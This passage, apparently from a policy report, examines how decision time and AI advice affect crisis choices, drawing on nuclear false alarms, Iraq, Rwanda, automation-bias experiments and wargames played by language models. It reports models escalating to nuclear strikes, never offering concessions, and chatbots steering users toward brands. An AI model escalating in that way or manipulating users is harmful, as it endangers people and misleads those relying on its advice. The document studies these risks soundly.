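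On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, with over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Test software running on NORAD's computers had simulated the attack, and its output had somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

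*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is mainly a memorandum from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, telling President Carter how officers had caught the error. Within a minute, officers at two other command centres noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A conference of the command posts judged the attack false in less than six minutes, though according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to be confident of this. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without him.

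The check worked because it did not depend on the computer that had failed. Hart and Goldwater explain that the system used two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars that track the missile. The satellites and some of the radars sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. Software could have compared the two streams in seconds, so faster analysis would have helped here. But the software would have had nothing to compare if engineers had not installed the separate lines years before.

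Officers did not always check warnings against direct sensor data before they reacted. In June 1980 a faulty chip put the digit 2 in place of zeros in NORAD's messages, which then falsely reported missiles, and bomber crews started their engines in response. Afterwards the Air Force told the duty officer to check NORAD's figures against the sensor data first under most conditions. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, which the GAO expected to prevent a repeat of the 1979 error (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

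Brown, who was defending his own department, concluded that the system was sound because people could override the machine's mistakes. One episode suggests he was overconfident. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. A second call raised the number of missiles to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The correction reached him before he had to do anything irreversible, but with little time to spare. The National Security Archive places this during the 1979 alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the Archive summarises, thinks the same errors could have led to something worse during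 political tension or Soviet missile tests.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a fault in the automated analysis. A satellite warning system that had been in formal service for nine months reported one American missile launch and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Chatham House cites an estimate of eight to fifteen minutes for checks. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, took about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

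Petrov's crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault. Chatham House adds that readings from other satellites in the network matched the alarm. No radar confirmed it. Chatham House writes that bad weather kept operators from checking the satellite's own pictures, whereas Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that they looked and saw no launch. Petrov then drew on knowledge outside the data. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he doubted that one would come without warning, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Investigators found that the software had misread sunlight.

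A faster version of the same software would have given Petrov the same false alarm sooner. Better software might not have raised the alarm at all. Chatham House accepts that programmers could teach a system that a first strike of five missiles would be odd, but they would have to think of every such oddity in advance.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig considers this somewhat exaggerated, because the alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and officers there were used to false alarms and would probably have recognised this one. Even if they had believed it, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. Under Soviet procedure, they would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The country could wait because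 it planned to retaliate with whatever survived. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets.

If Podvig is right, much of the safety in 1983 came from a decision about forces and procedures that planners had made slowly, more than a decade earlier. They had ensured that the Soviet Union would lose little by waiting, so nobody had to decide in eight minutes whether to fire. This reading rests on memoirs and interviews because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available. Podvig also notes that Russian doctrine since 2020 has openly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about a launch, although he suspects the basic procedure has changed little.

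### Iraq, 2002–2003

Time did not always help Kennedy either. Planners worked on the Bay of Pigs invasion for about a year before it failed in 1961. He recalled in the interview that his advisers were unanimous, "and the advice was wrong". Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq is a longer and better-documented example. A public inquiry under Sir John Chilcot spent seven years examining it.

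According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Tony Blair, the prime minister, and Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, began arguing in public in late February 2002 that Iraq was a threat that had to be dealt with. The Cabinet decided to go to war on 17 March 2003. In the intervening year the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote assessments, the UN Security Council negotiated and passed a resolution, and the Attorney General gave formal legal advice. After all this, ministers still believed the central premise, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and meant to add to them. Iraq had in fact dismantled its programmes.

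Most of the year was decision latency, with very little deliberation about that premise. The Inquiry describes an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had the weapons and was actively concealing them. Anyone who believes both can take an inspector's failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq hid them well. No news can then change the decision, so waiting loses its value. Nobody set out to test the belief, either. Before Blair met President Bush in Texas in April 2002, nobody requested or produced a formal, agreed analysis of the options. In July he wrote to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever", in a note whose proposals he had not discussed with his colleagues.

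The intelligence committee could have slowed the decision to go to war. *Britain went to war 'on flawed intelligence'* (The New Daily, 2016) reports that Chilcot thought the committee should have made clear to Blair that the evidence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons. Instead, the government presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", according to the Inquiry, as quoted in JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016).

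The legal advice came late. Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, advised on whether existing UN resolutions permitted an invasion on 7 March 2003, ten days before the Cabinet's decision and with troops already in the Gulf. At first he thought a further resolution would be the safest course, but within a week he came to the "better view" that the government could do without one. That view required Iraq to be in further breach of its obligations, and Goldsmith relied on Blair's assurance that it was, given in an exchange of letters on 14 and 15 March. This was a human check by a senior lawyer with the power to refuse, but he took the disputed fact from the person who wanted to act. The Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, but it called the way the government settled the legal basis "far from satisfactory".

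UN inspectors were the most likely source of new information from outside. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by early March they were reporting that Iraqi co-operation was far from perfect but improving. France, Germany and Russia wanted them to continue. But the United States alone set the date of the invasion, and Blair had accepted in January that it would come by mid-March, so the delay ended just as it was becoming more informative. The Inquiry concluded that the diplomatic options were not exhausted and that the war was not a last resort. Still, a few more weeks might not have changed minds. Even with access to the whole country after the invasion, an American-led team took until the autumn of 2004 to report that there were no stockpiles.

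An AI could have written the missing options paper in an hour and, if told to challenge the premise, might have shown how weak the evidence was. But it would have worked from the same intelligence reports, and someone in authority would have had to ask for the paper. Civil servants could have written one in 2002 with months to spare.

### Rwanda, 1994

Kennedy disliked slow government. In the same interview, he complained that it had taken "many weeks" to answer a Soviet note because so many departments and allies had to agree, and said that a president who did not push could "wait while the world collapses".

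In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters about an informant's report of hidden weapons and a plan to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. The mass killing began on 7 April. Two weeks later the Security Council cut the force to 270, then on 17 May authorised 5,500 troops. In late July, when the genocide was over, the force still had about 550. By the usual estimates, the killers had murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people in about a hundred days.

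Software could have shortened part of this delay. American and UN officials spent weeks negotiating the terms on which Washington would supply armoured vehicles, and an AI could have drafted a contract in minutes. But most of the delay came from governments that did not want to send soldiers, which no amount of analysis would have solved. It is also uncertain how many people a prompt decision would have saved, because the killers worked so fast that even troops sent in April would have arrived too late for many.

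The irreversible harm in Rwanda came from waiting. Sending peacekeepers would have been much easier to undo, because a government can bring them home if the mission goes badly. The case therefore supports objections to any rule that slows every decision about force equally, but it gives little reason not to pause before an attack.

### What a few cases can establish

Historians and officials study these episodes because of how they ended. A week of argument that led to a quiet compromise over a minor base, or a hasty decision that turned out fine, leaves far fewer records. So the cases can show that a mechanism exists, such as a lawyer's review missing a false premise, but not how often it operates.

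Warning systems are a partial exception, because there is a count of their alarms. Hart and Goldwater report that American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about signals that posed no threat, and another 78 about detections that might have. Only two alarms that year went to the next level, which brings in more senior officers, and none has ever reached the level that includes the president. The staff who dismissed the November alarm therefore had a great deal of practice, which a head of government facing the first use of a decisive capability would not have. The count also covers only false alarms. There was no real attack, so it cannot show whether the same officers would have been too slow to believe one.

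Podvig describes another incident, in the mid-1970s, in which a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised it as an error, and the remaining centre put its unit on alert. A single event isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it is a reason not to rely on one person's refusal.

None of the cases can show what would have happened with more or less time. Kennedy was guessing about the first 24 hours, though he was well informed, and Podvig's view that others would have caught the 1983 error is also a guess. Researchers can vary the deadline and hold the rest constant only by using volunteers or crises simulated with AI, where nobody is deciding about a real war.

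## Experiments with people who decide with AI advice

People who take advice from a machine can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as a human's. Either could lead a head of government to mistakenly attack a rival, by accepting an AI review that missed a false premise or by dismissing one that caught it.

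Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review that found people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation of varying accuracy. As a system improves, its users may therefore get worse at catching its remaining mistakes. Their example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

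### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Lawyers and ethicists who write about military AI often assume that officers will rubber-stamp its recommendations. Shereshevsky objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they frequently offer no empirical evidence. To test the assumption, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used it when deciding whether to approve strikes.

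Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the study's abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they report that explaining the AI's recommendations reduced participants' aversion to relying on the AI. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the difference in willingness.

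The experiments show that soldiers treated the two sources differently, but not which approvals were mistakes. An officer who wants more evidence before a strike that would kill many civilians is doing what human review is meant to do. The mistake may have been requiring less evidence from the human analyst. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Soldiers in Gaza reportedly approved targets in as little as 20 seconds, so people may behave differently in a real campaign.

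Explanations can also persuade people to accept advice they should reject. The trade outlet DOTmed describes an experiment in which physicians made diagnoses with AI advice. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 92.8% with a case-specific explanation and 85.3% with a more general one. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% with the case-specific explanation and 26.1% with the general one. The case-specific explanations led physicians to trust the AI sooner, whether or not it was right.

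Kahn and colleagues compared soldiers in training with civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had run with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The civilians were the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

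| Measure | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (share of all easier rounds with AI) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
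| Switched after advice from an adviser still undergoing testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. They switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The civilians ignored the information about testing. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

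Skill at the task may matter too. A score of 52% is barely better than guessing when there are two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. But a head of government facing the first use of a decisive capability would have had no practice rounds, and in that respect would be closer to the civilians than to the cadets.

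Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Their figures may not support this, because the civilian percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The percentages come from 1,592 rounds. If 702 people each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 rounds with advice in total. If so, participants who were already right and had nothing to change would count as averse to the algorithm. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable.

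*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that AI advice made no detectable difference. The 81 participants, all officer cadets, played the gunner at a remote weapon. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from an object-recognition AI, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the cadets made the lawful choice, though what the stranger was holding did in most versions of the test. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could mislead, which may have led them to ignore the labels, and a sample of 81 could easily miss a modest effect.

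In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. Nine features of the technology varied at random, including its purpose, its precision, how many civilians it killed and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

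Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most, with the highest level lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The greatest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount compared with no regulation. Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no difference to the officers' trust in their own AI, although in the theory of waiting a rival's speed gives a government a reason to hurry.

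The officers were rating something more like a weapon or a sensor than an adviser to the president, although Lushenko presents the study as one of trust in AI for strategic decisions. The descriptions also told them how many civilians the technology had killed and how much it had helped the mission. In practice, someone has to decide whether to act on an AI's advice before learning any of this. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The survey does show that senior officers' trust in AI depends on certain conditions.

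### Answers that people cannot check

The West Point and Australian cadets could check the advice with their own eyes. A head of government can't look inside a rival's computing centre and has to rely on other people's reports and on software analysis of those reports. Experiments with questions that people can't answer unaided are closer to that situation, and their results are more worrying.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and let participants answer "I don't know". Access to the AI almost eliminated that response, whether people asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. Participants with access gave correct answers about a third as often as those without it, and were nearly twice as confident.

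The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Fewer people should say "I don't know" when they have a reliable AI, but these participants had an unreliable one, and most did not notice. This matters for irreversible choices because a leader would have to say "I don't know" before asking for another week. If a fluent answer stops people from recognising that they don't know enough, they may never consider the value of waiting.

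Higher stakes helped somewhat. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed the AI's advice less and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without AI. A head of government has much stronger reasons to be careful than a volunteer playing for small sums, so AI advice might have a weaker effect on a leader. But leaders also face pressure to look decisive, which volunteers mostly do not.

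### What a deadline does

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked volunteers to play a doctor who treats sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing its medicine. Some volunteers had no AI, some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before they decided, some saw them only after giving a first answer, and the rest got a mixture.

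In an experiment with 316 people, some worked for twenty minutes against on-screen timers and others worked without them. People with timers relied too heavily on recommendations shown before they decided, and they were quicker with these than with the other kinds of help. The researchers did not find this pattern among people without timers.

An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated between five minutes with a timer and five minutes without one. Its results were mixed, but they suggest that time pressure has a lasting effect. People changed their behaviour when they first came under time pressure, and mostly kept the new behaviour after the timer was removed. If leaders respond similarly, a calm hour at the end of a rushed day may not restore their unhurried judgement.

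Two other studies had similar results. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. Their average reliance on the advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The difference is small, and with 280 estimates in each condition it could be partly due to chance. Their confidence only fell from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so people who relied more on the AI may not have felt any less sure. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people worse at telling good AI advice from bad, and their overall accuracy fell.

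The second of these studies also put some participants at risk of losing money. The risk led them to spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they did not use the advice any better, and their accuracy fell. Britain's year of preparation for the Iraq war also showed that people can take more time without using it to deliberate.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) tested the effects of time before and after AI advice separately. Participants worked on spatial reasoning and count estimation problems. They gave an initial answer without AI, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The effect of more time before the suggestion depended on the task. People who had more time after it were more likely to follow the AI.

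Cao and colleagues found that participants followed AI advice more when they had more time. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) later gave the opposite impression in *From 911 to Hospital*, writing in a review of earlier research that enough time after AI advice allows better evaluation and reduces blind adherence. But the adherence Cao and colleagues found wasn't necessarily blind. Their participants generally stuck to their first answers, so a longer look at a good suggestion may have persuaded some of them to correct a mistake.

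Anchoring, the pull that the first piece of information has on a judgement, could explain both Cao's result and Swaroop's. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people in a hurry stop too soon. On this account, Swaroop's hurried volunteers stayed close to the AI's recommendation because it was their anchor. Cao's participants were anchored on their own first answer, and extra time helped them move towards the AI. Swaroop and colleagues also mention work by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time reduced anchoring on an AI's recommendation. If this explanation is right, more time weakens the influence of whatever came first, which is usually the AI's analysis in an office that gets its AI-written papers within the hour.

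### Answering before the machine does

If the first answer has such a strong hold, making people commit to their own before they see the AI's might help. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion, which they called cognitive forcing functions. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), participants made decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Swaroop and colleagues report that answering first reduced over-reliance on the AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a leader who is free to switch such a procedure off might do so.

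People who commit to a decision before seeing AI advice may then give good advice too little attention. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in clinical imaging. Participants either saw an X-ray and the AI's findings together or gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. Swaroop and colleagues, citing this work, note that experts who have already put effort into a diagnosis may look less carefully at the AI's. They also report that the two versions took about the same time. Inattention to the AI's advice could be serious for the government in the worked example, because its AI was useful for catching false premises. A leader who had already committed to attacking might be the least willing to hear that a premise had failed.

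*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), by Jiayin Zhi and colleagues, varied both how long people had for a task and when they could use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants wrote an argumentative essay from a set of documents, a task closer to what a government's staff does. Fu explains in an article for the University of Chicago that people took about 20 minutes on average in pilot tests, so the researchers gave some participants 10 minutes and others 30. Participants had the AI throughout, only for the first third of the time, only for the last third, or not at all.

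When given 10 minutes, people who had the AI from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but when given 30 minutes, they tended to write worse ones. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but only slightly improved those of people who had the AI from the start.

The records of how participants worked suggest why. Those who began alone came up with many more arguments of their own when they had more time. Those who began with AI added very few to the ones it gave them and, according to Fu, went back to the source documents less often once they were writing. Among participants with 30 minutes, those who got the AI at the end produced about as many arguments as those who never had it, but showed less bias towards their own side.

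This bears on Goldfarb and Lindsay's hope that people will spend the time AI saves on harder judgements. Participants who had the AI from the start and 30 minutes to work had time to spare but made little use of it. If that holds for governments, giving staff three weeks after the AI has delivered its analysis would achieve less than giving them a few days before they read it. However, the advantage of starting alone was only a trend in the 30-minute group, and writing an essay is very different from deciding on an attack. The 10-minute result also suggests that starting with the AI is better when there is too little time.

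Asking people to reflect after the advice has arrived has a weaker record. *AI Watchdog*, an experiment from August 2026, studied chatbots that try to manipulate their users, for instance by steering them towards a particular brand. It reports that a simple warning at the right moment changed people's behaviour compared with no warning, but it found no detectable benefit when the warning also required a written reply. In the conversations with brand bias, the people who had to reply did not flag a single manipulative message. They also went along with the chatbot more often than any other group, though this difference could be due to chance.

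This result does not show that reflection is harmful. One warning worked significantly better than no warning and the other did not, but that is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the two warnings. The researchers did not measure how much participants deliberated, and they only hypothesize that composing a reply took attention away from the chatbot's message. A leader reading a legal memorandum is also in a different position from a shopper chatting with a sales bot. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a box marked "explain your reasoning" will protect anyone, since people can focus on filling it in instead of on the advice.

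### Waiting as a treatment in itself

None of these experiments isolates the cooling of anger, which was part of what happened during the old three weeks. A 2011 study without AI comes closer. *Let me sleep on it*, by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Many people turn down a small share even though refusing costs them money, usually because the offer seems unfair to them.

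Grimm and Mengel made some participants wait about ten minutes between seeing the offer and responding. Participants accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without the wait and 60% to 80% after it. They received no new information during the wait, so the change came from the delay itself or from what they thought and felt during it.

That is a large effect for a ten-minute delay. If it carried over to politics, a short pause could prevent some acts of retaliation that hurt the side that retaliates. It might also lead a government to accept terms it should refuse, since punishing unfair offers can deter others from making them. But the effect may not carry over, because the sums were small and the offence minor. Someone cheated out of a few euros may calm down in ten minutes, but the anger and fear that follow an attack on one's country can last for months, and officials who meet during that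 time may intensify them.

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a simulation with much higher imagined stakes. A volunteer in a virtual-reality headset plays the president of the United States, who hears that missiles appear to be on their way and has about 15 minutes to choose a response. In their trials, most people ordered a nuclear counterattack. The simulation illustrates how few people refuse a list of strike options when an officer is waiting for an answer. It can't show what an extra day would have changed, because the missiles would land within half an hour and volunteers know the attack isn't real.

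Stress also affects some abilities more than others. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high or low stress. Those under high stress still carried out the well-rehearsed steps on their checklists, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. A leader under strain might therefore follow a practised procedure and still fail to notice that it doesn't fit the situation.

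### How far a head of government resembles a volunteer

These experiments are best at identifying causes. When the experimenters assign the timer or the order of advice at random, a difference between groups that is too large for chance must come from the timer or the order. Historians can't draw the same kind of inference from the Cuban missile crisis, because nothing in it was assigned at random. The effects appear in ordinary people doing very different tasks, so it is reasonable to expect that a leader's judgement will also depend on what the leader sees first and whether there is a time limit.

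The effect sizes may not apply to government decisions. Participants in the timed experiments had seconds or minutes, and the longest condition in Zhi's study lasted half an hour. Nobody has randomly assigned officials to decide in an hour or in three weeks. The participants also received no new evidence while deciding, so extra time could help them only by letting them think. For a government, much of the value of waiting comes from news and from the other side's moves, so these studies probably understate how much three weeks can help. They may overstate the benefit of thinking time alone, because some large decisions get less than thirty minutes of close attention.

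A head of government also rarely reads AI output directly. Analysts use the system, their superiors summarise the result and a small group discusses it with the leader. Each of them can catch an error or pass it on, and an error that reaches the leader may look like the considered view of an entire ministry. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also cause over-reliance through its own rules, for instance by telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Their experiment tested people one at a time, so it could not measure this. It also could not measure errors of omission, which may be the more dangerous kind for a leader, who is unlikely to look for a false premise that no system has flagged.

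Averages are also of limited use when a single person decides. Swaroop and colleagues could predict how much someone would over-rely on the AI in the second half of a session from how that person behaved in the first half. In an exploratory analysis, only the people who did not over-rely were more accurate with the AI than both they and the AI were alone. Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance was more common among people who knew a little about AI than among those who knew a lot. A government's staff could find out before a crisis whether its leader over-relies on AI by running exercises in which some of the AI's advice is wrong and seeing whether the leader objects.

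## Simulated crises: the options language models propose and the effect of a deadline

A leader with only an hour to decide mostly has to choose from the options supplied, whereas three weeks would leave time to reject them all and have staff find others. In the example, the AI might offer the head of government four ways to wreck the rival's computing centres, each with a fair estimate of its chances, but leave out the options of privately warning the rival or waiting a week for better intelligence. A review that checks the list for errors would miss these omissions, because nothing on the list would be false.

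In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) imagine an AI adviser on the US National Security Council and expect it to affect the council's speed, perception and groupthink. To study what such an adviser might propose, researchers have mostly had language models play the leaders rather than the adviser.

In an early test, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five language models, now several generations old, in charge of invented countries (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). Eight countries chose from 27 fixed actions over 14 simulated days (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according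 to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that the most escalatory model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop by turn 40. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won.

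On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 steps. The models received a description of each step but not the number that Payne used for scoring.

| Type of action | Steps | Hidden values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, ceasefire proposal, symbolic restraint |
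| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| Non-nuclear pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protest, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Moving weapons forward (175), one tactical strike (450) |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes (725), threat to cities (850), final warning (950) |
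| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. In one of those wins, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike.

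The deadline had little effect on the other two models. On the hidden scale, Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. Claude still escalated far in both conditions, with a median peak of about 850. A government that tested only Claude or only Gemini would have concluded that deadlines make little difference.

Some of these figures overstate what happened. Payne counts any action at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, although the steps at 850 and 950 are threats, so a model could cross the threshold without firing anything. The 17% is one case in six, and those six count both sides of the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, but only because the simulation sometimes made a nuclear move more extreme at random, to imitate accidents. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725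 in the other. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war, which it did once.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models took in the 21 games was sending forces back to their starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. For an adviser, the lack of concessions matters more than the nuclear strikes, because a president would notice a proposal to bomb a capital but might not notice that nobody had proposed a compromise like the one over the missiles in Turkey that helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962.

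The rules contributed heavily to the models' reluctance to concede, however. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so conceding usually meant losing territory. One scenario included a warning that backing down would set off a "cascade of defections" among allies. The ladder had no option to make a concession in exchange for one from the other side. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people under the same rules might have avoided concessions too.

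### What the deadlines changed

Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines and the open-ended games. The deadline games involved a winner-takes-all race for minerals, an expected nuclear first strike, a plot to overthrow the government, and a military standoff. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. In the first-strike briefing, Payne told each model that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. A model might well escalate after reading that, even without a deadline.

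Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause. Earlier rounds also support this, because GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate when it played the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. Payne gives no figures for those rounds, so they are weak evidence.

The deadlines did not shorten the time for thinking, because the models went through the same stages of reasoning on every turn of every game. With a deadline, the models knew which turn was last, and the opponent could do nothing after it that affected the outcome. A model that launched a nuclear strike on that turn would not face the consequences that a real government would. Payne's result therefore does not show whether a decision made in an hour is worse than one made in three weeks.

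A leader who asks the AI adviser for options will probably include the estimate that the rival may be ready within two months. With a model like GPT-5.2, that date might make the proposed options more violent. The staff could check for this effect by submitting the request twice, once with the date and once without it.

The first-strike games also showed that the choice of model can matter a great deal. Claude began one game by pulling its forces back, noting that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could start the war its side feared. A head of government with a doubtful report about a rival needs that warning. Claude escalated later in the game and won. In another game with the same briefing, Gemini launched a full nuclear attack on turn four.

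### Whether games between models are evidence about advice

Games between models produce data about models, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way of studying human judgement under pressure, including which intelligence the players discount and whether a team restrains its members or urges them on.

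Panda and Reddie's objection holds against anyone who reads Payne's games as a forecast of how two human governments would behave. But the options an AI adviser would give a leader depend on the model, so data about models are the right kind of evidence. Their explanation for the escalation also strengthens the worry about AI advice. They point out that published work on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on those texts would show the same slant when asked for options.

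Matlin (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, opposing letting any wargame that relies on language models inform policy without an auditable safety case, but supporting the use of such games to stress-test models that influence decisions.

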